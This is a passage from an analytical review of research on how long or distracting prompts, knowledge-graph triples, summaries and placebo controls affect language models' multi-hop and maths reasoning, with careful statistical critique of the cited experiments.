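Short-prompt scores varied by up to about two points between conditions, so small differences in the table mean little. On MMLU, the loss was similar in every condition, which is good evidence that length caused it. On the task of adding variables, however, essays lowered scores far more than spaces did, and putting the evidence next to the question more than halved the loss from spaces. Distraction and distance therefore both mattered for that task, in addition to length.

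The drop in performance with masked tokens is the most surprising, because the model attended to exactly the same text as in the short prompt. Du and colleagues link it to earlier work that attributes such drops to a bias in the positions used during training.

The drops of 13.9% to 85% in the abstract are percentage points, and they come from the two small open models, Llama and Mistral 7B, with essays as the extra text. The detailed results include smaller drops, such as 5.4 points for Llama on GSM8K with 7,500 tokens. Retrieval also wasn't always perfect. In the case with the 85-point drop, the share of problems that Llama could copy exactly fell by 17 points. The copying test shows only that a model can reproduce the evidence when instructed to, and the model may still fail to attend to that evidence when it answers directly.

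When Du and colleagues added spaces, the three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, mostly lost much less accuracy than the two small models. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, and Gemini improved on GSM8K by 6 to 9 points. The exception was Claude's score on MMLU, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so many of Claude's replies probably broke the required format or gave no answer. Du and colleagues did not run the copying test on the closed models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so the evidence that length alone hurts accuracy comes mainly from the two small models.

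*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in Qwen3-8B. The model retrieved a fact from a fixed position perfectly in inputs of up to 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy at tracking a variable through six steps fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. A model that can find "Ana Petri" in a long input may therefore still fail to use the name in a chain of facts.

### Reciting the evidence first

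Du and colleagues' remedy is to call the model twice. The model first copies out the relevant evidence from the long input, then answers the question from a new prompt containing only that evidence and the question. On GSM8K with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without the essays, so a few points of the gain may come from the restatement or the extra call.

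GPT-4o gained less. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, its score on the harder of two question-answering tasks rose from 68.4% to 72.4% with 32,000 tokens of input. On the easier task with 128,000 tokens, its score stayed at 88.2%. The recited evidence is in ordinary sentences, so a model doesn't need triples to get this benefit. The method depends on accurate copying, because the second call can't recover anything the first one missed.

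### Extra text and reasoning models

Reasoning models also do worse when the input contains irrelevant text, partly because they reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed text from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad maths problems. All five models they tested wrote less reasoning and scored 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points lower. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and its average reasoning length fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876. Gemini 3 Flash lost the least, falling from 82.8% to 80.3%.

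The plays rarely seemed to confuse the models, which mentioned them briefly, if at all, and went on to the problem. On an easier set of maths problems, most of the reduction in Qwen3-32B's reasoning came after it had found its first candidate answer, which suggests that it checked its work less. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues deleted the last 64 tokens of its reasoning and let it continue. The model finished reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when it also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

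They then took the reasoning that two models had written with the plays in the prompt, and added an instruction to check everything again. With the plays still in the prompt, Gemma 4 31B improved from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they removed the plays before it continued, it reached 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it scored without the plays from the start. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, from 67.8% to 69.3%, compared with 74.5% on the problems alone. Triples might therefore help a reasoning model by letting it check its answer more, but only if they replace a long passage rather than being added to it.

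Shortening the input can't remove difficulty that comes from the question itself. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) separates the effects of prompt length and proof length in logic problems. At first, problems with longer proofs also had longer prompts, and a statistical analysis attributed nearly all the loss of accuracy to prompt length. When questions with short and long proofs shared the same context, longer contexts and longer proofs lowered accuracy by comparable amounts. Accuracy on questions that required no inference fell from 99.1% to 85.5% as the median context grew from 133 tokens to 2,604. *ProgramDistill* (2026) also found that software tasks with more dependent repairs were harder even when the agents' contexts were about equally long.

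### Replacing documents with triples or summaries

Baker and colleagues tested whether shorter documents would solve the position problem. Llama 2 7B extracted triples from each document, and a separate model, BART, wrote short summaries. Both cut the documents to less than half their length on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. These are some of the results when the necessary documents came first:

| Form of the documents | Words per MuSiQue document | GPT-3.5, HotpotQA (%) | GPT-3.5, MuSiQue two-hop (%) | MPT-7B, MuSiQue four-hop (%) |
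|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 85 | 76.7 | 56.2 | 23.2 |
| Summaries | 32 | 60.1 | 39.5 | 26.1 |
| Triples | 35 | 56.1 | 34.7 | 33.0 |

GPT-3.5 lost about 20 points when triples replaced the full text. It did better with summaries about as long as the triples, so sentences seem to have kept more of the necessary information. Since different models wrote the triples and the summaries, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

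Baker and colleagues report that shorter documents reduced the effect of position but also lowered overall accuracy. For triples, much of this reduction is a result of the lower scores. On two-hop MuSiQue questions, moving the two necessary documents from the start to the adjacent positions where GPT-3.5 did worst lowered its accuracy by 15 points with full documents (10th and 11th positions) and 9 points with triples (5th and 6th). In both cases, it lost about a quarter of its correct answers. With summaries, it lost only about an eighth, and its worst positions were again the 10th and 11th.

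Triples helped weaker models more. MPT-7B, a small open model, did better with triples than with full documents on four-hop MuSiQue questions, regardless of where the evidence appeared in the input. On HotpotQA, with the necessary documents placed first, a version of Llama 2 without instruction tuning scored 3.1% with full documents and 25.8% with triples. It scored 12.2% with no documents, so the full text lowered its score. Removing text can therefore be worthwhile, even when some facts are lost, if a model can barely handle the whole input.

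Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step over the triples lowered its HotpotQA accuracy to between 28% and 35%, below the 40.6% it scored with no documents. The model may have relied on incomplete triples instead of facts learned in training, or declined to answer when a link was missing.

### Two facts instead of 500

Zahn and Chana got a much better result by keeping every triple and selecting the necessary ones after the question arrived. Their stored triples, called Knowledge Objects, also record a source, and a program looks them up by subject and relation. They wrote 19 two-hop questions about 500 drug facts, such as "What is the IC50 of the drug that inhibits both EGFR and ALK?" (IC50 measures a drug's potency). The model answered 31.6% of the questions correctly with all 500 facts in the prompt and 78.9% with Knowledge Objects.

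These percentages correspond to 6 and 15 correct answers out of 19. Standard 95% confidence intervals are about 15% to 54% for the first and 57% to 91% for the second. The advantage is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 47 points.

Finding individual facts doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% on single look-ups among 500 facts. However, Zahn and Chana don't name the model that answered the two-hop questions, so it may have been a different one. The example also requires more than following two named links, because the model has to find every drug that inhibits EGFR and every drug that inhibits ALK, then identify the one on both lists. In Detkov and colleagues' tests, current models followed simple chains perfectly but had difficulty with graph searches, which this task resembles more closely.

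The Knowledge Objects system also split each question into steps, and its four errors came from splitting questions badly. The result therefore combines the effects of decomposition and a shorter input. Zahn and Chana could have separated these effects by giving the model the same sub-questions with all 500 facts still in the prompt, or the original question with only the two necessary facts. It's also unclear how a look-up by subject and relation found the drug in the example, since the drug is the unknown subject.

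### Focused Chain-of-Thought

A structured input can also shorten a reasoning model's output. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), a model first lists the facts in a maths problem without solving it. A second prompt gives the reasoning model only these facts and the question, with instructions to use nothing else and to cite each fact by number. For a problem about buying fruit, the list might be:

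- Fact 1: price per apple: $2
- Fact 2: price per pear: 1.5 × price per apple
- Question: total cost of 2 apples and 2 pears

The list omits the original problem's statement that Eve wanted to eat more healthily. Struppek and colleagues put each fact in numbered tags, but the facts are short phrases that don't have to fit a triple's three slots.

The tests used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. When GPT-5 mini wrote the facts, the models generated about a third to half as many tokens on three sets of word problems, usually with similar Pass@5, the share of problems with at least one correct reply out of five. On MATH-500, Qwen3 14B's output fell from 4,931 tokens to 2,437, while its Pass@5 fell from 99.4% to 98.6%.

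Several variations on this test show where the saving came from:

| What Qwen3 14B received | Pass@5 (%) | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 99.4 | 4,931 |
| Original problem, with a short instruction to use only its facts | 99.2 | 4,246 |
| Tagged facts, with full instructions | 98.6 | 2,437 |
| Tagged facts, with the short instruction | 99.2 | 3,184 |
| Facts run together as plain text | 98.4 | 2,707 |
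| Tagged facts and the original problem | 99.2 | 2,898 |

The structure itself made little difference, since the same facts run together as plain text kept about 90% of the saving. The plain-text prompt also left out the instruction to cite facts by number, so even the remaining difference may not come from the format.

Output was still 41% shorter when the model received both the facts and the original problem, so leaving out the original wording wasn't essential either. The instructions mattered more. With the same short instruction in both conditions, replacing the problem with tagged facts saved 25% of the tokens, about half the headline saving. The full instructions account for much of the rest, so part of the method's effect comes from telling the model to stick to the facts it has.

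This can also raise accuracy, as an example from GSM-Hard shows. The dataset replaces the numbers in ordinary maths problems with unusual ones. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three and bakes with 4,933,828, and she sells the rest for $2 each. Given the original problem, Qwen3 14B treated the large number as a possible typing error, tried several smaller ones and answered $16.13. Given the extracted facts, it eventually used the large number and gave the expected answer, −$9,867,630. Across the dataset, its Pass@5 rose from 71.9% to 77.0% with the extracted facts. Struppek and colleagues acknowledge that telling the model to take the numbers literally might produce the same gain without extracting any facts.

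### What Pass@5 hides

Pass@5 can conceal a large loss of reliability. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in five is:

Pass@5 = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

If a single attempt succeeds 80% of the time, Pass@5 is 99.97%, and if it succeeds 50% of the time, Pass@5 is 96.9%. The single-attempt success rate could fall by 30 percentage points while Pass@5 fell by only about 3. Someone who asks a question once gets only one reply, and even with five, they usually couldn't tell which was right. Struppek and colleagues use Pass@5 as their only measure of accuracy, so their results don't show whether a typical reply was as accurate as before.

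Scores on MATH-500 were also close to the maximum. Qwen3 14B's score fell from 99.4% to 98.6%, so the problems with no correct reply in five rose from three to seven out of 500. This difference may be chance, and average accuracy per reply would be a much more sensitive test.

GPT-5 mini wrote the facts, but the token counts exclude its output, which averaged only 126 tokens per problem on MATH-500. More importantly, this stronger model has read the problem and decided what matters. Struppek and colleagues told it not to solve anything, but one example in its prompt turns "70 times as many as the initial number" into 70(20000). That is a step towards the solution, and LaMDA often got this kind of step wrong in Wei and colleagues' equation test.

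When the models wrote their own facts, the saving remained but small models lost accuracy. Qwen3 4B fell from 98.8% to 93.8% on MATH-500, so the number of problems without a correct reply rose from 6 to 31. The 0.6B model fell from 90.2% to 24.4% and produced validly tagged facts for only about 1% of the problems. Giving its facts to a larger model didn't make up for the poor extraction. Qwen3 14B scored 41.2% with the 0.6B model's facts, compared with 92.8% with the 4B model's. In Baker and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 also worked from a smaller model's triples, which may be one reason it did badly.

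### Is shorter reasoning better?

Struppek and colleagues treat shorter reasoning as a gain in efficiency, but in Rodionov and colleagues' tests it came with fewer checks and more mistakes. We can't tell from the number of tokens alone whether a model reasoned more efficiently or skipped checks and made more mistakes.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. Models usually write more about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so the fall doesn't by itself show that stopping earlier would improve the answers. *ThinknCheck* (2026) gives this warning about its own results, in which a small fact-checking model did best with reasoning of medium length.

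Comparing replies of different lengths to the same question avoids much of this problem. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) does this and finds that length matters mainly for questions a model sometimes gets right. On those, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as the average correct reply, or slightly shorter. Models got easy questions right at almost any length and failed the hardest ones regardless of length. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable.

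Reasoning models often continue long after they could have answered. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut short four models' correct solutions to maths problems. On average, the last 61% to 93% of the steps were unnecessary for the right answer, depending on the model and the problem set. Extra steps can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, interrupted models after each step and made them answer. Most of these models worked with images as well as text. Stopping at the first correct answer raised MM-Eureka's score on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, from 72.8% to 82.4%. However, stopping there requires already knowing the answer. The method also inflates accuracy, much as Pass@5 does, because it counts a question as correct if any of many interrupted replies is right.

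Long reasoning also adds to the context a model has to read. *RecaLLM* (2026) reports that models became worse at copying a fact from the prompt after solving a maths problem, even when their solution was correct. They often invented the value even when the experimenters supplied the right key and the exact words that came before the value. A triple written after thousands of tokens of reasoning may therefore be less accurate than one written at the start. The paper proposes having the model mark a span for copying and using software to allow only text from the prompt within that span.

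### When compression removes what the answer needs

Whether compression helps depends largely on whether the system has the question when it shortens the text. In Du and colleagues' remedy and in Focused Chain-of-Thought, the model has the question when it selects what to keep. Baker and colleagues shortened each document separately and without using the question. Shortening documents this way may remove a fact that seems minor in its own document but is the only link to the answer.

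Zahn and Chana measured this kind of loss by having models summarise a collection of facts and then answer questions about individual ones. When the summary was half the length of the original, Claude Opus got 80% of the questions right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 25%, and GPT-5.4 got none. At one-tenth of the length, no model got more than 15% right. These figures are uncertain, because in a separate test Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 40% of 20 questions from a summary about 1/37 the length of the original, and responded that it lacked the information for the rest.

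Lost conditions can be harder to notice than lost facts. Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual project requirements in a long conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. After three rounds of summarising, an average of 46% remained, and the model carried on with the defaults. A summary of Ana Petri's film deal could drop the condition about the ending in the same way.

Selecting text after seeing the question makes it less likely that needed information is left out, but it can still happen. Struppek and colleagues found cases where the extracted facts omitted an instruction to answer as a percentage, so the model answered 0.05 instead of 5%. Omissions are especially likely with multi-hop questions, because the second fact often has no obvious connection to the question. Suppose the question asks where the director of *The Salt Road* was born. The sentence saying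 that Ana Petri was born in Lund mentions neither the film nor a director, so a selector could easily discard it before finding out that she directed the film.

In some tasks, almost nothing can be safely left out. *AgentLongBench* (2026) includes puzzles that can't be solved without every earlier clue. Systems that retrieved or remembered only part of the history did worse than models that received all of it, despite the longer input. Keeping the original text alongside the extracted facts is safer in such cases. When Struppek and colleagues did this on MATH-500, Pass@5 rose from 98.6% to 99.2%, but the model generated 19% more tokens and the input was no longer shorter than the original problem.

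## Placebo tests of structured context

Filler can raise a recent model's accuracy and a longer input can lower it, so comparing prompts with and without triples doesn't isolate what the triples contribute. Medical trials handle a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. The equivalent here is placebo context, text that looks like the structured context but lacks its useful content.

### What each control removes

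Adding a block of triples can bring in new facts, store an intermediate result, add computation, remove irrelevant text, cue a format or use extra model calls. Each control has some of these same effects, so they can't explain a difference in results between that control and the triples.

| Control | What the *Salt Road* prompt contains instead of the two triples | Explanations it removes |
|---|---|---|
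| No addition | Nothing | None |
| Filler of equal length | As many dots as the triples have tokens | Added computation |
| The same facts as prose | Ana Petri directed The Salt Road. Ana Petri was born in Lund. | New facts, the stored result and, if the lengths match, added computation |
| Random triples | Two triples about a river and a footballer | Added computation and the format cue |
| Shuffled triples | (The Salt Road, directed by, Lund), (Ana Petri, born in, the composer) | Added computation, the format cue and the presence of the right names |
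| Entities without relations | The Salt Road, Ana Petri, the composer, Lund, Graz | The presence of the right names and, if the lengths match, added computation |

None of these controls by itself accounts for removed text or extra calls. If triples replace the passage, the control has to replace it too. If a model needed two calls to extract the triples, the control should also use two calls, for instance to write the same facts as sentences.

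The list of entities is a useful test of whether the relations help. It contains "Ana Petri", the bridge entity, but does not connect her to the film, or to Lund rather than Graz. If the list raises accuracy as much as the triples do, the relations have added nothing to accuracy.

The way a program shuffles triples affects the result. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning rather than question answering, describes two procedures. One shuffles all the subjects and all the objects separately and leaves the relations in place. The other keeps each subject with its relation and repeatedly swaps objects between pairs of triples. Either could produce (The Salt Road, directed by, Graz), which a model can recognise as nonsense, or (Ana Petri, born in, Graz), which is plausible but false. Plausible falsehoods may lower accuracy, which would make the true triples look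 more helpful than they are.

A test therefore needs the condition with no addition as well as the placebo:

triples − nothing = (placebo − nothing) + (triples − placebo)

If a placebo lowers accuracy by 5 points and triples raise it by 2, the triples beat the placebo by 7 points, but someone who adds them to a prompt gains only 2.

### Triples against a list of names

Li and Du (2023), in *Leveraging Structured Information for Explainable Multi-hop Question Answering and Reasoning*, included a control without relations. They gave GPT-3.5 only the paragraphs needed for each question, then added triples that the same model had extracted from those paragraphs. Because the paragraphs stayed in the prompt in every condition, the triples couldn't help by removing text. They also contained no outside facts, unless GPT-3.5 invented some. In the main tests, the model also reasoned step by step before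 answering.

They extracted triples in two ways. In the two-stage method, the model first lists the entities in a paragraph and then writes the relations between them. In the one-stage method, it writes the triples directly. For the control, a program took the entities from the two-stage method and listed every pair without a relation. For the film passage, this list would include (Ana Petri, Lund) and (Ana Petri, Graz).

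| Added to the paragraphs (exact match, %) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 | 43 |
| Every pair of entities, without relations | 62 | 46 |
| Two-stage triples | 64 | 49 |
| One-stage triples | 61 | 47 |

The pairs alone produced 3 of the 5 points that the two-stage method gained on HotpotQA (60%) and 3 of the 6 it gained on 2WikiMultihopQA (50%). They did better than one-stage triples on HotpotQA and produced 3 of the 4 points that one-stage triples gained on 2WikiMultihopQA. Li and Du prefer recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, because it agreed best with their own judgements of which answers were right. Measured by recall, the pairs produced 49% of the two-stage gain on HotpotQA and 69% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

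These shares are rough because each dataset had only 500 test questions. A single score near 50% has a sampling error of about 4.4 points either way. Comparing two prompts on the same questions is more precise, but the precision depends on how many answers change between right and wrong. A gap of 3 points is a net change of 15 questions, which could be 15 improvements and no losses, or 70 improvements and 55 losses. The table shows how many answers can change before the gap is no longer statistically significant (McNemar's test, 5% level).

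| Gap in points | Net change in questions | Largest total number of changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | About 20 |
| 3 | 15 | About 50 |
| 5 | 25 | About 150 |
| 6 | 30 | About 220 |

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) altered the worked examples in a prompt, and 196 of 800 answers to maths problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At that rate, about 120 answers would change in a 500-question test. The full gains of 5 and 6 points from two-stage triples would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the gains from pairs over nothing, and from triples over pairs, could all be. If 15% of answers change, a test needs about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point gap. Li and Du also rounded their scores to whole percentages, which could shift any of these gaps by up to a point.

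The list of pairs also differs from the triples in length. Li and Du give the number of pairs as k² for k entities, but the pattern they print lists each pair only once, which would make k(k − 1)/2. For twelve entities, that is 144 or 66 pairs, probably many more than the triples from the same paragraph. The list sometimes exceeded GPT-3.5's input limit. Since long inputs tend to lower accuracy, and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler in other tests, a shorter list might well have scored higher. The relations would then account for even less of the gain.

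It is unclear why a list of names without relations helps. It may supply possible answers in the short form that scores well on exact match. Shorter answers can't be the whole explanation, because recall also rose, and shortening an answer doesn't add any of the reference's words. Listing the names might also make GPT-3.5 less likely to garble one. With only the paragraphs, it gave a German singer's birthplace as "Germany Sing", although the paragraph had the right town, Gräfelfing.

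Li and Du also judged whether 100 of the model's reasoning chains were factual and grounded in the paragraphs. They accepted 81 with paragraphs alone, 87 with pairs and 88 with two-stage triples. The relations therefore accounted for only one of the seven additional accepted chains.

In another comparison on HotpotQA, the benefit nearly disappeared. With step-by-step reasoning, F1 was 71.6% with paragraphs alone, 71.4% with pairs and 72.8% with two-stage triples, against 73.3%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the main comparison. When the model answered without reasoning first, adding structure lowered F1 from 62.8% with paragraphs alone to 60.7% with pairs and 59.3% with triples. Recall rose with triples but precision fell, probably because the model was giving longer answers. A study that reported only one of these settings or measures could have concluded that triples help, hurt or make little difference.

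### Random triples that contain the answer

In Li and Du's tests, the paragraphs already contained the answer. In *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023) tested triples as a source of new facts, with no passage in the prompt. Their method, KAPING, retrieves triples about the entities named in the question from a knowledge graph, ranks them by similarity to the question, and puts the top ten above it. As a control, they used ten random triples about the same entities.

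These are results for some of the eleven models on 1,466 questions from WebQSP, a set of questions that people asked online, with triples from Wikidata:

| Model and number of parameters (accuracy, %) | No triples | Random triples | Relevant triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 0.8 billion | 10.3 | 17.9 | 23.7 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 23.9 | 37.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 48.5 | 52.1 | 60.4 |
| T0, 11 billion | 44.2 | 47.7 | 58.7 |
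| OPT, 13 billion | 32.4 | 38.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 67.6 | 60.6 | 69.6 |
| Average of all eleven | 32.9 | 38.3 | 50.7 |

On average, random triples produced 5.4 of the 17.8 points gained. That figure may overstate the placebo effect, because ten random facts about the right entity often include the answer. Baek and colleagues found the answer in the random triples for 22.6% of these questions and in the relevant triples for 64.4%.

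This makes it possible to test for a placebo effect. If triples helped merely by being there, random ones would produce a larger gain than their share of answers could explain. They didn't, either here or in two other tests, with triples from another graph (Freebase) and with questions from Mintaka:

| Questions and graph | Random triples: prompts containing the answer (%) | Random triples: average gain (points) | Relevant triples: prompts containing the answer (%) | Relevant triples: average gain (points) |
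|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, Freebase | 25.1 | 7.7 | 60.6 | 18.4 |
| WebQSP, Wikidata | 22.6 | 5.4 | 64.4 | 17.8 |
| Mintaka, Wikidata | 11.5 | 2.1 | 25.4 | 6.1 |

In each test, the gain was roughly proportional to how often the triples contained the answer, except with random triples, where it was somewhat smaller. New facts could therefore explain nearly all of the average improvement. This check is rough because harm from irrelevant triples could offset a benefit from the format.

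Random triples lowered the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy by 7 points. With relevant triples, its accuracy was 8.9 points higher than with random ones but only 2 points (29 questions) higher than with none, and that 2-point gain may be chance. The smallest models seem to benefit much more, but the scoring may exaggerate this. Baek and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the reply contained it anywhere, so a model that only repeated the triples would get credit whenever they included the answer.

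The sentence introducing the triples also affected accuracy. The usual prompt described them as "meaningful to answer the question". When Baek and colleagues changed this to "might be meaningful", the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 51.4% on questions for which the triples lacked the answer, and fell slightly, from 74.2% to 72.9%, on questions for which they contained it. Some of the harm a placebo does may therefore come from describing it as meaningful in the prompt.

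Baek and colleagues also tested the same facts as prose, using a separate model to turn each triple into a sentence. T5 3B did better with sentences (43.3% against 40.4%), and OPT 6.7B scored almost the same with both. T0 11B did better with triples (58.7% against 53.2%), but it scored 44.2% without any facts, so sentences still gave it most of the improvement that triples did. The conversion may also have changed the meaning of some facts, as Baek and colleagues suspect it did when they used the sentences for retrieval.

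### Changing the graph and keeping its size

The models tested in KAPING are now old, and the random triples they were given sometimes contained the answer. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) ran stricter tests on six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 125 questions about Wikidata. The database query that produces the correct answer identifies the triples on the path to it. Each prompt combined the triples on this path with other facts about nearby entities, for a total of 50 triples.

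In one test of four of the models, Canedo kept the path to the answer and replaced the other triples with ones from an unrelated question. An average of 23 of the 50 triples were on the path, so at least half of a typical prompt changed. F1 went from 57.9% to 58.3%, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of −1.9 to +3.1 points. The neighbouring facts therefore neither helped nor distracted the models much more than unrelated ones did. In Dai and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT, however, neighbouring triples helped even without the path. The models in Canedo's test already had the path, so they had less need for hints.

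In another test, Canedo replaced all 50 triples with another question's. This is close to a pure placebo because it removes the useful facts but keeps the number and format of the triples. When the models were instructed to use only the supplied facts, F1 fell from 57.9% to 0.5%, compared with 3.5% when the prompt contained no facts. When they were also allowed to use their own knowledge, F1 fell from 62.7% to 23.1%. They scored 29.9% with no facts and an instruction to answer to the best of their knowledge, so the wrong triples may have done some harm, but the instructions also differed. GPT-5 scored higher with the wrong triples (38.7%) than with none (33.4%).

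Canedo withdrew an earlier finding because of a similar mismatch. The original test compared models told to use only the supplied triples with models that had no triples and could answer from memory. The graph appeared to lower F1 by 8 points on three-step questions and by 34 points on four-step ones. When both conditions had the same restriction, the graph raised F1 by 27 and 15 points, respectively, though the gain on the twelve four-step questions could be chance. Most of the apparent harm came from forbidding the use of memory in only one condition.

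Irrelevant facts also falsely appeared to help because the two conditions used different questions. Canedo had skipped the 25-triple prompts for questions with too few triples, and the remaining questions were easier. Prompts with 25 triples scored 73.7%, while prompts with only the path scored 59.1%. On the 77 questions that both conditions shared, the path alone scored 75.2%.

The format made little difference when the relation names were readable. Canedo wrote the same 50 triples in seven ways, and the five with readable names all scored between 58.0% and 58.9%. One of the five, a technical notation, averaged 2,383 tokens and the simplest averaged 644, so the extra tokens had no measurable benefit. The simplest format, which Canedo calls prose, only joins the three parts of each triple without brackets, as in "Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea". The other two formats scored about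 50%, probably because they used Wikidata's codes in place of relation names, so a model had to know that P166 means "award received".

Canedo's models normally gave the answer first and then listed the triples they had used. Canedo also tested the reverse order, which lowered F1 by 2.1 points, although slightly more of the listed triples were in the prompt. For LaMDA, putting the reasoning after the answer had removed the whole benefit. The order may matter less here because some of these newer models can reason before they write any visible text. The test used 125 questions, so the small drop could also be chance.

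*The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues, 2026) used the widest range of controls but didn't measure whether answers were correct. Three models wrote hypotheses for 100 battery-science problems, given 15 to 18 triples about each. The controls were another problem's triples, the same triples with permuted relation labels, names without relations, and relations with placeholders instead of names.

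The main measures are of how much of the supplied graph reappears in the hypothesis. Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated 29 percentage points more of the objects from real triples than from random ones, Llama 3.1 70B repeated 3.8 points more, and Mistral 7B repeated less than one point more. This suggests Gemini is more selective about what it copies, but not that its hypotheses are better.

Some of the other differences follow from the definitions. The score for using relations is zero when the prompt contains only names, because there are no relations to use, and all of these scores are zero by convention when there is no graph. The list of names was also less than half as long as the full graph. Sourav and colleagues had a materials scientist rate five sets of hypotheses without knowing which were written with a graph. The ratings favoured the graph, but the researchers had chosen five cases in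 which the model repeated every object from the graph when it was given the graph and none when it wasn't. They didn't include hypotheses written with a random graph, so the ratings can't rule out a placebo effect.

In other kinds of machine learning, random graphs have worked about as well as the graphs they replaced. In *Coherence by Construction* (2026), adding an artificial graph to scarce training data improved one model's ranking of missing links in a real graph by 8% to 12%, and a random graph of the same size helped almost as much. In *KnowsTFM* (2026), models for tabular data improved when a biological knowledge graph restricted which columns they could connect, but a random graph with as many links did about as well. Neither kind of model reads triples as text, so these results are mainly a warning that, without a random-graph control, a gain can be wrongly credited to the graph's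 content.

### Worked examples with invalid reasoning

The placebo can also go in the worked examples instead of the question's context. Wang, Min and colleagues did this with ordinary chain-of-thought, using text-davinci-002. In one of their examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35; the problem is to find how many remain. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. In the invalid version, the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39. The answer is still correct, but the steps don't justify it, and the 6 has no basis in the problem.

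Other versions kept the reasoning valid but made it irrelevant to the question, or shuffled the order of its parts. Bamboogle is a set of 125 two-step factual questions.

| Reasoning in the worked examples | GSM8K (accuracy, %) | Bamboogle (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| In shuffled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| About something else | 11.0 | 23.9 |

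Examples with invalid reasoning kept 73% of chain-of-thought's gain over examples with no reasoning on GSM8K, and 76% on Bamboogle. The paper's summary gives a higher figure, more than 80% to 90%, because it compares total performance, which includes questions the model could answer without any reasoning in the examples. Irrelevant reasoning kept almost none of the gain, and on GSM8K it scored below examples with no reasoning. Adding step-by-step text was therefore not enough to produce the gain.

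Only the reasoning in the examples was invalid. When the model answered a new question correctly, its own steps were almost always valid, so the experiment doesn't show that invalid reasoning leads to correct answers. The examples seem to have prompted the model to write relevant steps in a sensible order, which it already knew how to do. The same limit applies to the test of random triples in Chain-of-Knowledge's worked examples.

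Wang, Min and colleagues also tested the names and relations in the worked examples separately. On Bamboogle, F1 was 34.0% when they replaced the names with unrelated ones, and 29.4% when they kept the names but replaced the wording that connects them. The relations may therefore matter at least as much as the names, though Bamboogle is so small that the 4.6-point gap equals fewer than six fully correct answers.

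Newer models may rely so little on worked examples that corrupting them reveals nothing. According to *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), adding noise to the examples mostly made little difference to Qwen2.5 models on maths problems, especially the largest models. But *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which accuracy was lower with ten fully derived examples from other tasks in the same scientific field than with no examples. A prompt with worked examples of triples therefore needs a control with equally long examples of something else, as well as any control for the triples themselves.

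### A generated instruction file and an irrelevant one

A July 2026 test matched length more closely than any of the experiments above. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) studied "skills", reusable instruction files that a program adds to a model's prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one for each of four kinds of work: cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing reports. Each file contained a procedure, worked examples and reference notes.

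The control was a file about setting up office supplies, with the same layout as the real file and within 1% of its length. Huang ran nine model configurations three times on each of 56 tasks and counted a task as passed if at least two of the three runs succeeded.

| Added to the task | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.3 |
| Generated instruction file | 67.5 |
| Irrelevant file of equal length | 66.9 |

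None of the differences was statistically significant. The generated file did 0.6 points better than the irrelevant one, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.2 to +3.4 points. It turned 26 failures into passes and 23 passes into failures. Without the control, the drop from 68.3% to 67.5% could have meant that the harm from a longer prompt, which grew from an average of 287 tokens to 1,293, offset the benefit of useful advice. The comparison with the irrelevant file gives little support to that explanation, because useful advice should have made the generated file beat an equally long file without it.

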